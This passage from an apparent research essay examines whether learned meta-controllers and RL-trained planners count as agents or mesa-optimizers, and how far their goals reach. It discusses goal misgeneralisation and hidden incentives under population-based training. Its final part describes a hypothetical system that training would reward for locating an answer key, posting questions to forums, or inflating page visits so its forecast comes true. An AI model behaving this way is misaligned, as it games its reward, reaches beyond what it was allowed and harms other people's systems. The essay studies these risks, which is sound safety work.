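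The argument for treating the training method as decisive is that supervised learning supplies the right output for each input, whereas reinforcement learning judges a choice by what comes later. It can therefore reinforce choices that gain nothing by themselves, such as revealing the first bit in the two-bit problem. Over millions of episodes, this favours networks whose early choices set up later ones, and people usually take such behaviour as a sign of having a goal. If the argument is right, designers who want an inference system without goals should keep reinforcement learning out of it.

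### One gradient with two descriptions

MCTSnet is a hard case for this argument, because its training is supervised and reinforcement learning at once. Its search policy learns by REINFORCE, with the log-probability of the expert's move as the reward, but Guez and colleagues note that the same loss also has a purely statistical reading. The search path z is then a hidden variable, and training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data:

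E_z[log p(a* | s, z)] ≤ log E_z[p(a* | s, z)]

Suppose the network can search only two paths, each with probability one half. It gives the expert's move a probability of 0.8 after one path and 0.2 after the other. The left side is the average of the two logarithms, −0.92, and the right side is the logarithm of the average probability, −0.69. Taking the better path more often raises both sides.

If a single weight sets the probability of each path through the standard logistic formula, the slope of the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × (log 0.8 − log 0.2), or 0.35. A program can calculate this slope without trial and error by using ordinary calculus and summing over both paths. It can also draw a path at random and apply REINFORCE, which gives −0.11 for the good path and 0.80 for the bad one, averaging 0.35. Both methods push the weight in the same direction and by the same amount on average. Programs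 sample in practice because a search with 25 simulations has far too many possible paths to sum over, whereas PonderNet has only a few stopping points.

Using REINFORCE can't by itself make the search policy an agent, because it only estimates by sampling a gradient that a faster computer could calculate exactly by summing over every path. The policy may still be an agent, but that depends on what the training rewards and what the network learned to do.

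The two descriptions match exactly only when later improvements are not discounted, and the best version of MCTSnet did discount them. Reinforcement learning is the more natural description of that version. However, the discount also reduced how much later improvements counted in training each simulation's choices, so the version that best fits the name "reinforcement learning" was trained with a shorter horizon.

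### Sampling from a posterior by maximising reward

A proved correspondence extends this point beyond a single network. Generative flow networks build an object piece by piece, such as a molecule from chemical fragments. Training aims to make each finished object x appear with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is a positive score and Z is the sum of the scores of all possible objects. If x is a scientific theory and R(x) is its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data, the network samples from the Bayesian posterior, which gives each theory's probability given the data. Bengio and colleagues propose using such methods in "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain the world without acting in it.

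Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, proved that learning to sample in this way is a reinforcement-learning problem. Their theorem needs these conditions:

- The construction steps form a finite graph without loops, and the result of each step is certain.
- A fixed "backward policy" P_B assigns, to each partial object s′, a probability for every state s that could have come just before it.
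- A step from s to s′ earns log P_B(s | s′), and finishing the object earns log R(x).
- There is no discount, and the agent earns an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1.

The policy that maximises this total is then the flow network's own sampling policy. More generally, the value of any policy π at the start is

V^π = log Z − KL(q^π ‖ P_B)

Here KL measures how far the policy's distribution over construction sequences, q^π, is from the target distribution defined by R and the backward policy. It is zero only when the two are identical. Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, increasing the reward is equivalent to matching the target more closely.

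The intermediate rewards keep objects that can be built by several routes from being produced too often. Suppose X and Y have the same score, but X can be built by two routes and Y by only one. With a reward only at the end, the best policy under the entropy bonus takes all three routes equally often, so it produces X two thirds of the time. With a uniform backward policy, the intermediate rewards add log ½ to the total for each route to X. This halves the route's weight, so the policy produces X and Y equally often. Earlier researchers missed this correction and concluded that the correspondence held only when every object has a single route.

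The entropy bonus matters even more. In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) point out that without it, and with a reward only at the end, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring object. If two theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, that policy would report the first one every time. The original flow-network paper tried PPO and reported poor results, which Zykova-Myzina and colleagues attribute to the missing rewards and an inadequate treatment of entropy. When they corrected both, their version of PPO learned faster and from less data than the standard flow-network objectives on benchmarks that included generating molecules.

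The correspondence also covers the usual training losses. "Trajectory balance" is a squared error that penalises a mismatch between the probability of building an object and the probability of taking it apart, so it doesn't look like reward maximisation. Tiapkin and colleagues showed that when the samples come from the current policy, its average gradient points in the same direction as a policy gradient that uses an estimate of log Z as the baseline. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) extended the reward correction to whole construction sequences and matched more of these losses to known reinforcement-learning algorithms. The theorem doesn't cover a backward policy that is also being trained, because the rewards would then change during training.

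A developer could therefore train the inference part of a system like Scientist AI with PPO and, at the optimum, get the same sampler as with a loss that doesn't involve reward. Bengio and colleagues instead distinguish between maximising a reward and matching it. Maximisation may settle on any one policy that does well, whereas matching aims to find all the ways in which the reward can be high.

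The distinction between matching a reward and maximizing it can blur, however. In their molecule experiments, Tiapkin and colleagues raised each molecule's predicted protein-binding score to a power β between 4 and 16. If one molecule scores twice as high as another, the network should produce it 16 times as often when β is 4, and more than 65,000 times as often when β is 16. The method is still reward matching, but at high values of β it behaves much like a search for the best molecule. The score also reflects what a chemist wants, whereas a posterior reflects only a prior and the data, and the algorithm's name doesn't indicate either difference.

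### A Sokoban agent without a separate controller

If planning in a network came from reinforcement-learned meta-controllers, a network without one shouldn't plan. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent Sokoban agent with no world model, no search tree and no component for choosing computations. Its memory is a stack of grids laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square. Three layers update these grids, and all three run three times before each move. The designers fixed this amount of computation, so the agent chooses only its moves.

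The agent's reward was 10 for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for each step. After a billion steps of play it solved 99% of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and an imagination-augmented agent retrained under the same conditions solved 84%.

Good play could come from pattern recognition alone, so the researchers also tested whether more time to compute helped. They made trained agents do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same, but the network kept updating its memory. This raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. A network that only matched patterns would have no obvious use for the extra steps, but the test doesn't show what the agent was computing during them.

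### Reading and changing its plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the future behaviour of an agent of this design from its network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own steps. Both predicted far better when given the activations than when given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

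The predictions, when drawn on the board as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate during forced thinking time, which helps explain why it is useful.

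A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the plans directly. They made levels with a short and a long route to the same end. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along it in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of similar size. The arrows also moved to the new route, so the agent seems to have formed a different plan rather than taken the long route by accident.

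During the agent's first 50 million steps of training, the probes became accurate at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking. This is a correlation, but it fits the intervention results well.

### How it gains time to think

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), reports behavior that bears directly on the need for a meta-controller. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removes about three quarters of the early circles.

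The researchers then retrained the agent with an option to stand still at a lower penalty. The lower this penalty was, the more standing still replaced walking in circles, while the total number of wasted steps stayed about the same. Some circles may be accidents, but most seem to give the agent time to think. The agent had no internal action for thinking longer, and it learned to get the same effect with external actions. A system designed without a meta-controller may therefore still learn to manage its computation.

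### How the network builds a plan

The 2024 study found no sign that the agent compared plans by their value, but reported this conclusion with low confidence. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights and found that individual channels of the memory, which hold one number per square, stand for moves in one direction. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

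1. The network marks a few likely moves next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Its weights extend each route by a square at a time, and turn corners when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a route and erase it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that carry routes cut the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels cut it by 41.3%. After a 1.4-fold increase in the weights that extend routes, the agent solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

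Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for possibilities that score well on an objective it represents internally. They also find that this internal score differs from the training reward, because the reward penalises every step but the strength of a route doesn't depend on its length. The agent still tends to take short routes because they connect first. "Search" is a fair word, since two routes do coexist and compete, which the 2024 study had failed to find. Whether the strength of a route amounts to an objective is less clear, since the researchers infer this from how the numbers spread and suppress one another.

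Planning of this kind may also occur outside Sokoban. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to find food and avoid predators in a large world while seeing only a small part of it. The agents, which had no world model, explored in widening loops and later went straight back to food they had found. This is weaker evidence for planning, because returning to a remembered place may not require comparing possible futures.

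### What reinforcement learning may still add

The Sokoban agent shows that planning doesn't need a separate meta-controller, but the whole network was trained by reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether planning needs that training. In 2019 Guez and colleagues also trained networks of this design to imitate an expert. The larger one again did better on new levels, but they measured only how well the networks predicted the expert's moves. None of these studies probed an imitation-trained copy for plans or tested it with extra time, which would be the most direct way to separate the effect of the training from that of the design.

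Walking in circles is good evidence that assigning credit over many steps matters. Each circle immediately loses reward and helps only if it prevents a later mistake. Training an agent to copy an expert move by move would not encourage circling unless the expert also circled. But other kinds of training can take later results into account. The proposer in the 2017 spaceship system learned from gradients that flowed back through a series of suggestions. MCTSnet's labels came from a long search that usually solved the level, so each label reflected what would work dozens of moves later.

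Exploration is another plausible difference, since trial and error can find strategies that nobody demonstrated or intended. But exploration isn't limited to agents. A flow network has a score for each theory but no sample of good theories to copy, so it must search for them. Bengio and colleagues compare this to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. Exploration makes the results of training harder to predict, but what the system can try and what earns reward determine whether its discoveries concern the outside world.

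The strongest reply is that although MCTSnet's search policy explores and receives credit for later improvements, its reward comes from a label stored before the search began. No choice of branch can change the label, so training reinforces influence only over the prediction. The same is true of a flow network that learns a posterior from fixed data. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, earns reward by moving boxes, so training reinforces whatever computation helps to move them. Bengio and colleagues rely on this difference when they propose to keep Scientist AI's training objective independent of its interactions with the real world.

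| System | What earns reward | Can its choices change the world it gets reward from? | How far credit reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTSnet | Probability of a stored label | No | The rest of one search, discounted |
| Flow network for a posterior | Match with a prior and fixed data | No | The whole construction |
| Recurrent Sokoban agent | Boxes on targets, in few steps | Yes | Later moves in the level |

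Whether the reward depends on the world seems to matter most. Long-range credit assignment makes elaborate strategies possible, and exploration helps training find them, but a system can gain by changing its surroundings only if its score depends on them. The choice between maximising and matching comes next, because a maximiser concentrates on whatever scores highest, even where the score is wrong. A developer can get any of these features wrong without using a reinforcement learning algorithm. For example, if a forecasting system trains on outcomes that its published predictions helped cause, its labels depend on its own behaviour, even though most engineers would call the training supervised.

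## Is a learned meta-controller an agent?

Researchers use "agent" in at least five senses. Some apply to almost anything with a policy, and others exclude most trained networks, so knowing whether a system's score depends on the outside world isn't enough to decide whether the system is an agent.

### Five accounts of agency

In the textbook sense, an agent is anything with a policy in a decision process. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the version common to decision theory, economics and AI, in which an agent selects a policy to optimise an objective. This definition is easy to satisfy, because whoever writes down the decision process also draws the line between agent and environment. Internal RL, for example, uses reinforcement learning to steer a pretrained model's activations. Kobayashi and colleagues count that model, which computes how to move the robot's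 legs, as part of the environment, so the agent is only the policy that picks codes.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a predictive sense. An observer takes the "intentional stance" by treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and the stance is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal and a tendency to take the best action for it. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

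P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average probability that the goal descriptions give to the observed actions, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. AlphaGo's policy network is easier to describe as an agent. It reacts to each position without searching, but "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

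MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a continuous scale instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a given utility function U, they take the most random policy that reaches each attainable average of U. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

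MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ_D (log π_maxent(D | inputs) − log(1/n_D))]

The sum is over decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at each. Suppose a meta-controller makes one choice, whether to imagine or stop. Each option is better in half of the scenes, and both mistakes are equally bad. A controller that picks the better option 80% of the time scores 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19. Always picking the better option scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, while always imagining scores 0 because it is right only half the time. MacDermott and colleagues get the same 0.19 and 0.69 for a mouse choosing which way to go for cheese.

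Kenton and colleagues propose a causal definition, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice usually moves in the direction it steps. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slid the opposite way, a mouse that had learned of the change would step in the other direction. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. For a choice to count as an agent's decision, the system must also stop responding to such changes when the choice no longer affects anything.

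In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that does this, so whether a system is one depends on its internal workings. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it runs no search, even though a person optimized its design to keep water in. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that "mesa-optimizer" means the network that carries out the search, not a subagent inside it.

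The most recent of the five accounts comes from LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, base agency on three pillars:

- Affordances are the actions available to the system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others, and to favour behaviour that leads to them.
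- Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including learning, memory and reasoning.

Each is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

### Verdicts on four systems

The table applies these accounts to four trained policies with fixed weights. The predictive verdicts are estimated from reported behaviour, not calculated.

| Account | 2017 meta-controller | MCTSnet simulation policy | Thinker | Internal RL policy |
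|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive | Borderline | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | No | No | Only if its world model keeps learning | No |
| Mesa-optimizer | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, with its world model | No sign of search |
| Three pillars | Low | Lowest | Highest of the four | Intermediate |

In the predictive sense, the 2017 meta-controller is a borderline agent for the same reason as a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues note that a thermostat can be described about equally simply as a device ("start heating if the room is too cold") or as an agent ("keep the room near the set temperature"). The meta-controller also has short descriptions as a device ("it takes more steps in harder scenes") and as an agent ("it minimises the total loss"). But to use the agent description, an observer must also know how much another step would improve the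 burst. That description also fails when each step adds a lot to the loss, because the entropy bonus made Hamrick and colleagues' controller imagine too often.

Whether treating MCTSnet as an agent helps predict its behavior depends on which part is considered. An observer could predict many of the simulation policy's choices from the small network inside it that imitates expert moves, without mentioning a goal. But the whole program solves most Sokoban levels, so assuming that it wants to solve the level predicts its moves well. Guez and colleagues rewarded it only for matching stored labels, never for solving a level. The goal came from those labels, which an expert search produced while trying to solve levels.

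A fixed set of labels therefore doesn't prevent a system from being an agent in the predictive sense. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) leaves a system's origin out of its formal account. One could object that origin should count, but leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to predict behaviour, because what a program does next depends on its current weights and inputs, however it got them.

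Thinker is the hard case for the causal account. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt once its weights are fixed. But suppose the rules of Sokoban changed so that the player could pull boxes, and Thinker's world model learned the new rule. Imagined moves would now have different results, so Thinker's real moves could change even though its policy network had not. The policy and world model together would then have adapted. If the world model were also frozen, Thinker would keep planning for the old game. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, and a policy never trained with pulling might use the new predictions badly.

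Thinker is also the strongest candidate for a mesa-optimizer, because it compares lines of play by their predicted returns before it makes a real move. Its designers built in the predicted returns and the means of searching, so this is not the unintended optimisation that mainly concerns Hubinger and colleagues. Thinker still fits their definition, and their first example is a network with a built-in tree search.

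It is less clear whether MCTSnet as a whole qualifies as an agent. It searches, but researchers would have to examine its memory vectors to find out whether they contain anything like a score. Its simulation policy by itself only turns a vector into probabilities. The 2017 meta-controller, a network with two layers of 100 units, also does only this and doesn't compare alternative sequences of computation.

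Of the three pillars, affordances differ most clearly between the systems. MCTSnet's simulation policy can only pick branches. The 2017 meta-controller decides when the ship fires but not in which direction. The internal RL policy chooses where a robot goes next, and Thinker chooses every move in the game.

Goal-directedness is harder to judge for MCTSnet. Fornasiere and colleagues want training to be "consequence invariant", meaning that it gives no feedback about the effects of a system's predictions on the world. MCTSnet meets this condition because its labels are stored. They also call for a myopic training signal and rule out objectives that optimise for anticipated future performance. MCTSnet's search choices do get credit for later improvements, but those improvements all happen before the network releases its prediction, so they aren't effects of the prediction. MCTSnet therefore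 seems to satisfy consequence invariance, though it may not satisfy the broader requirements about myopia and future performance.

### Judging a part and judging the whole

Judging the agency of one part of a system can mislead an analyst about the whole. Kenton and colleagues show this with actor-critic training, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses the estimates to choose actions. The actor and critic together steer towards reward, but an analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would see accuracy as the objective and wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its environment. The researchers' method correctly identifies two agents. Treating the pair as a single agent that seeks reward is also accurate, though less detailed.

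The 2017 system raises the same problem, because training adjusts the proposer to reduce the task loss and the meta-controller to reduce the total loss. If the causal model includes training and has one variable for the total loss, Kenton and colleagues' method should find two agents. If the model instead splits the total loss into the task loss and the computation penalty, the proposer and the meta-controller both respond directly to the task loss, and the method would merge them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly merges agents that share a utility, and that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes.

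Even if a meta-controller optimizes only for the number of imagination steps and the quality of the landing, it may be a mistake to conclude that the spaceship agent is harmless. The proposer picks the burst, and the meta-controller affects how good that burst is.

### Changing the price after training

A simple test shows what the causal account implies for the 2017 meta-controller. Its inputs are the goal, the scene and the history of earlier proposals and predictions. They do not include τ, the penalty for each imagination step, and each of the 21 controllers was trained with a single value of τ.

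Suppose someone trains a controller with a penalty of 0.0134 per step, then raises the penalty to 0.152 without further training. The controller's inputs stay the same, so its probabilities of imagining and stopping do too. Hamrick and colleagues report no such test, but the result follows from the design. If the controller averages six steps, its total computation penalty rises from 0.08 to 0.91. Imagination could save at most 0.466 on the five-planet scenes, so the controller would keep imagining as before even though it would now be better not to imagine at all.

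Changing the penalty for each step changes how the controller's actions affect the total loss. The controller doesn't adapt to this change, so on the causal account it is not an agent that minimises the total loss.

The frozen controller fails the test because its design gives it no way to detect the change. It has no input that could carry information about the change, and it can't learn from one episode to the next. One could object that the test is therefore unfair, since a person who hasn't heard about a price rise won't buy less either. Kenton and colleagues also require that the system be able to learn of the change, as their mouse can over repeated trials. But a person, unlike the controller, can learn of the change by reading a price tag.

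The obvious fix is to add the penalty for each step as an input and train one controller on many penalties. That controller would probably take fewer steps when the penalty rose, but it would still be a small network with a fixed rule that now has one more input. If the designers later penalized something new, such as switching between world models, it would fail again. Passing the test at many penalties would show that the controller had trained on a wide range of them, and I would hesitate to call that a change from non-agent to agent.

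Even the frozen controller might take a different number of steps if the planets' gravity doubled and the world model learned this, because the history would then contain different predictions. The history gives the controller information about the ship's motion but not about the penalty on computation. Whether the change in steps counts as adaptation again depends on where the boundary is drawn. The controller's own rule is unchanged, but the whole system's rule for choosing a burst from a scene is different.

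### Does retraining count as adaptation?

As a group, the 21 separately trained controllers did adapt, taking fewer steps on average when the penalty per step was higher. Hamrick and colleagues in effect ran the test that the causal account requires. They changed the effect of an action, let the system learn about the change through training, and measured the resulting policy. The system that passes this test is the controller together with its training process.

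Kenton and colleagues accept this conclusion. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat plus its design process as an agent, and do the same for a reinforcement-learning policy plus its training. They regard this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

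Retraining explains why the controller's choices suit a particular compute penalty, but it is a poor guide to what the controller will do after training. The right thing to test for that is the frozen network, which doesn't respond to changes in the penalty. If developers kept REINFORCE running while the system was in use, the deployed system would respond, because it would include the process that adapts. So on the causal account, a meta-controller can stop being an agent when its developers switch off learning, even though its behaviour the next day is exactly the same.

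### Steering a search, representing a goal and pursuing it

Much of the disagreement about meta-controllers comes from running together three claims:

- The controller steers a search, so its choices affect which computations happen and how good the result is.
- It represents a goal, so something in its activations stands for an outcome and influences its choices.
- It would pursue that goal in new circumstances, including ones where the cues it relied on in training no longer lead to the goal.

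None of these follows from the one before it. A controller could steer well by reacting to surface features of the input, without representing what the search is for. A network can also represent a goal that it doesn't have. Kobayashi and colleagues could read the current subgoal from their pretrained model's activations, but that model was predicting the moves of expert agents. They found its estimate of the expert's subgoal, which it could form without having that subgoal itself.

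Hubinger and colleagues give an example that shows what testing the third claim would require. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it earns a reward for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would behave identically throughout training. They would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, so good results on new mazes with red doors would not show which goal the agent had learned.

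| System | Steers a search | Represents a goal | Pursues it when the cues change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 meta-controller | Shown, with more steps in harder scenes | It receives the target as an input, but its use of it is untested | Untested |
| MCTSnet simulation policy | Shown, as it beats random simulations | Apparently untested | Apparently untested |
| Thinker | Shown, as random imagined moves do much worse | It receives predicted returns and acts on them | Apparently untested |
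| Internal RL policy | Doesn't apply, as it picks subgoals | Shown in the pretrained model, not in the policy | Partly tested |

In the internal RL result in the last column, when people chose the subgoals, the model completed them in new orders and longer sequences. This is evidence that it can pursue a given subgoal in new circumstances. But the policy that later picked the subgoals had trained with reward on the new tasks, so its success there doesn't show what it would do if the task changed again.

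A comparable test for the 2017 meta-controller would be easy to build. In training, a ship that starts close to a heavy planet may usually need more imagination. An experimenter could create scenes with the same start in which the proposer's first burst is already good. The controller would be tracking the benefit of further computation if it stopped early in these scenes, but following the cue of a nearby heavy planet if it kept imagining. The existing result that it takes more steps in harder scenes fits either explanation.

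A high MEG score wouldn't settle whether a controller is an agent either. MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the policy meets. They note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different early choice leads them into different parts of the environment. To separate real goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour, they suggest measuring behaviour under deliberate changes, as the causal account does. They also hope to apply their measure to a network's hidden states, which might show more directly what a controller represents.

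### The thermostat objection

A thermostat has a policy, so it is an agent in the textbook sense, and it is a borderline case in the predictive sense. One objection is that if a device this simple can count as an agent, knowing that a meta-controller is an agent doesn't help anyone decide whether to worry about it. Even a brick counts as an agent if an observer may propose any goal, because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, any system perfectly optimises the objective of doing exactly what it does.

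MEG avoids the trivial case if the researcher chooses a utility over outcomes rather than over the system's own actions. This matters for meta-controllers because the number of imagination steps is little more than a count of the controller's own choices. If the utility could reward any particular number of steps, a controller that always took exactly four would appear perfectly goal-directed. The total loss, fixed in advance, or the quality of the landing would be a better utility.

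The usual reply to the objection is that agency comes in degrees. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that researchers shouldn't ignore thermostats when they study agency, even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. If that is right, no experiment will settle whether a meta-controller is an agent. It is then more useful to ask which description best predicts its behaviour, and in what range of situations.

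I think this reply is correct, but the degrees have to measure something relevant. The highest possible MEG score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each. A thermostat that chooses every minute whether to heat, and always makes the uniquely best choice, would score 1,440 × ln 2, or about 998, over a day. The 2017 meta-controller makes at most ten choices per scene, so with a single world model it can't score more than 6.9. If MCTSnet's simulation policy makes 100 choices among four moves, its limit is 139. The thermostat scores far higher because MEG measures the evidence that a system's choices aren't random, not how much the system knows or can do.

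The three pillars handle this comparison better because they keep those qualities separate. A thermostat has a clear preference and a direct effect on the room, but almost no intelligence. The 2017 meta-controller can use detailed predictions of a spaceship's path, but it has very few affordances. However, Fornasiere and colleagues give no scale for any pillar and no rule for combining them, so two people could agree on every fact about a meta-controller and still rank it differently.

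## How far does such a controller's goal reach?

Calling a meta-controller an agent doesn't tell us how much of the world its goal, if it has one, could be about. The way it is trained partly answers this, because training can reinforce a choice only through consequences that affect the reward. Four features of a system determine which consequences affect the reward.

- What the reward measures. A score based on a stored label stays the same whatever happens in the world, while a score based on clicks doesn't.
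- Which actions are available. A policy that can only pick branches of a search tree has fewer ways to affect anything than one that can send messages.
- How long results count. If credit ends with the current question, training doesn't reinforce a choice for making the next question easier.
- What memory survives between problems. A system that can store notes could carry out a plan over many questions, while one that starts afresh would have to work out the same plan each time.

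These features limit what training can reinforce, but they don't guarantee what a network will do in unfamiliar conditions. It may pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training, as in Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example.

| System | What earns reward | What it can choose | How long results count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 meta-controller | A good landing, minus computation penalties | Which model to run, or to stop | One burst |
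| MCTSnet's simulation policy | Probability of a stored label | Which branch to simulate | One search, discounted |
| Three-mode language model | A correct answer, with a bonus for brevity | NoThink, Short or Long, then the text | One response |
| Maze agent of Jensen and colleagues | Goals reached | Whether to simulate, and where to move | 20 seconds |
| Internal RL policy | Completing a sequence of subgoals | The next subgoal | One task |
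| Thinker | The game's reward | Imagined and real moves | The rest of the level, discounted |

The first two controllers are narrow in every respect. Thinker's goal reaches much further within a level. Its discount in Sokoban is 0.97 per real move, so a reward fifty moves away still keeps 22% of its value. Training can therefore reinforce an imagined push that helps avoid a dead end much later.

The table has no column for memory because the entries would all be the same. None of these systems was designed to carry information from one problem to the next, except in its trained weights, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about the fourth feature. The nearest exception is the last test in *When to Plan*, where planning in one task reduced the need for it in later ones. But the meta-controller's reward covered only time spent on the current task, so it was not rewarded for doing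 extra planning that would save time on later tasks.

### A longer horizon than the designers set

A short horizon in the training code may not keep a learner short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a second layer of selection can undo the short-sightedness.

In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each on a single step is 0. However, predicting above 0.5 for B makes A exactly 0 at the next step. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes A's variance from the error at the next step. This lowers the total expected error over two steps whenever that variance is more than 0.25, but a learner trained to reduce only the current step's error gains nothing from it.

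Ordinary gradient descent learned to predict 0, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, yet the learners often predicted more than 0.5 for B. A learner that happened to do so had smaller errors afterwards, so selection favoured it. The researchers found the same problem in a game where each learner plays against its past self and is meant to optimise only for the current round.

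One remedy is to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none stays long enough to benefit from changes it has made. This worked in two simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift sooner and faster.

A developer who trains twenty meta-controllers and keeps the one with the best record over a month of use adds a similar layer of selection. If a controller can affect later questions, that selection may favour one that does, even though the training code rewards each question separately. This could hardly have mattered in most experiments on meta-controllers, because the practice problems don't affect one another.

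### One question-answerer, three changes

A hypothetical system shows how each feature can extend a controller's goal. A network answers factual questions by giving a probability to each possible answer. Before the network answers, a meta-controller can run any of several simulations or stop. The reward is the log-probability of the stored correct answer, minus 0.1 for each simulation run. Each question has its own reward, and the system keeps no memory between questions.

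A simulation that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.8 improves the score by 0.29, so it is worth running if the penalty for running it is 0.1 but not if it is 0.3. Training reinforces useful simulations and well-timed stops, and the reward depends only on the current question.

The discussion of the changes below relies on arguments about incentives, not experimental findings. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the score, "revealed" if training would teach it to a learner with enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the learner actually behaves that way. The arguments show only that an incentive would be present.

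#### Sharing the compute bill

Suppose 50 questions share the total penalty for computation equally, but each keeps its own reward. A simulation that adds 0.1 to the total penalty then lowers its own question's reward by only 0.002. Training would favour running the simulation for a gain of 0.01, although the penalty to the whole batch is ten times that gain. Every question would therefore use too much computation.

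Training could instead maximise the total reward for the batch, with a fixed allowance of simulations. A simulation is then worthwhile only if no other question would gain more from it. Such training could reward the controller for neglecting a hard question to save simulations for several easier ones, provided it has an input for how much of the allowance is left. If the system could also store results, training could reward a simulation that hardly helps with the current question but helps with later ones.

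The goal would now cover the whole batch but still concern only answers and computation. The goal would extend to the users if the answers influenced which questions came next, because an answer that discouraged follow-up questions would save simulations.

Such behaviour doesn't appear automatically, since the language models that Fan and colleagues tested hardly favoured the more valuable exam questions. But the researchers didn't train the models on a shared budget, so their results don't show what that training would produce.

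#### Adding a live web query

If penalties are again counted separately for each question, and a live web query replaces one of the simulations, choosing that query is an external action because it reaches other people's computers. The reward still depends on a stored answer, which the query can't change. However, training would reward any query that makes the answer easier to find, including one that locates the answer key or posts the question on a forum and then reads the replies. The penalty of 0.1 doesn't account for any trouble this causes others.

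The incentive becomes stronger if the correct answer also comes from the live world. Suppose the question is whether a web page will get more than 10,000 visits today, and it has had 9,996 so far. Without influencing the outcome, the system would have to give each answer a probability of one half, for a score of −0.69. If every query counts as a visit, five queries guarantee that the answer is yes. Those queries lower the score by 0.5, so the system ends up with −0.5, an improvement of 0.19.

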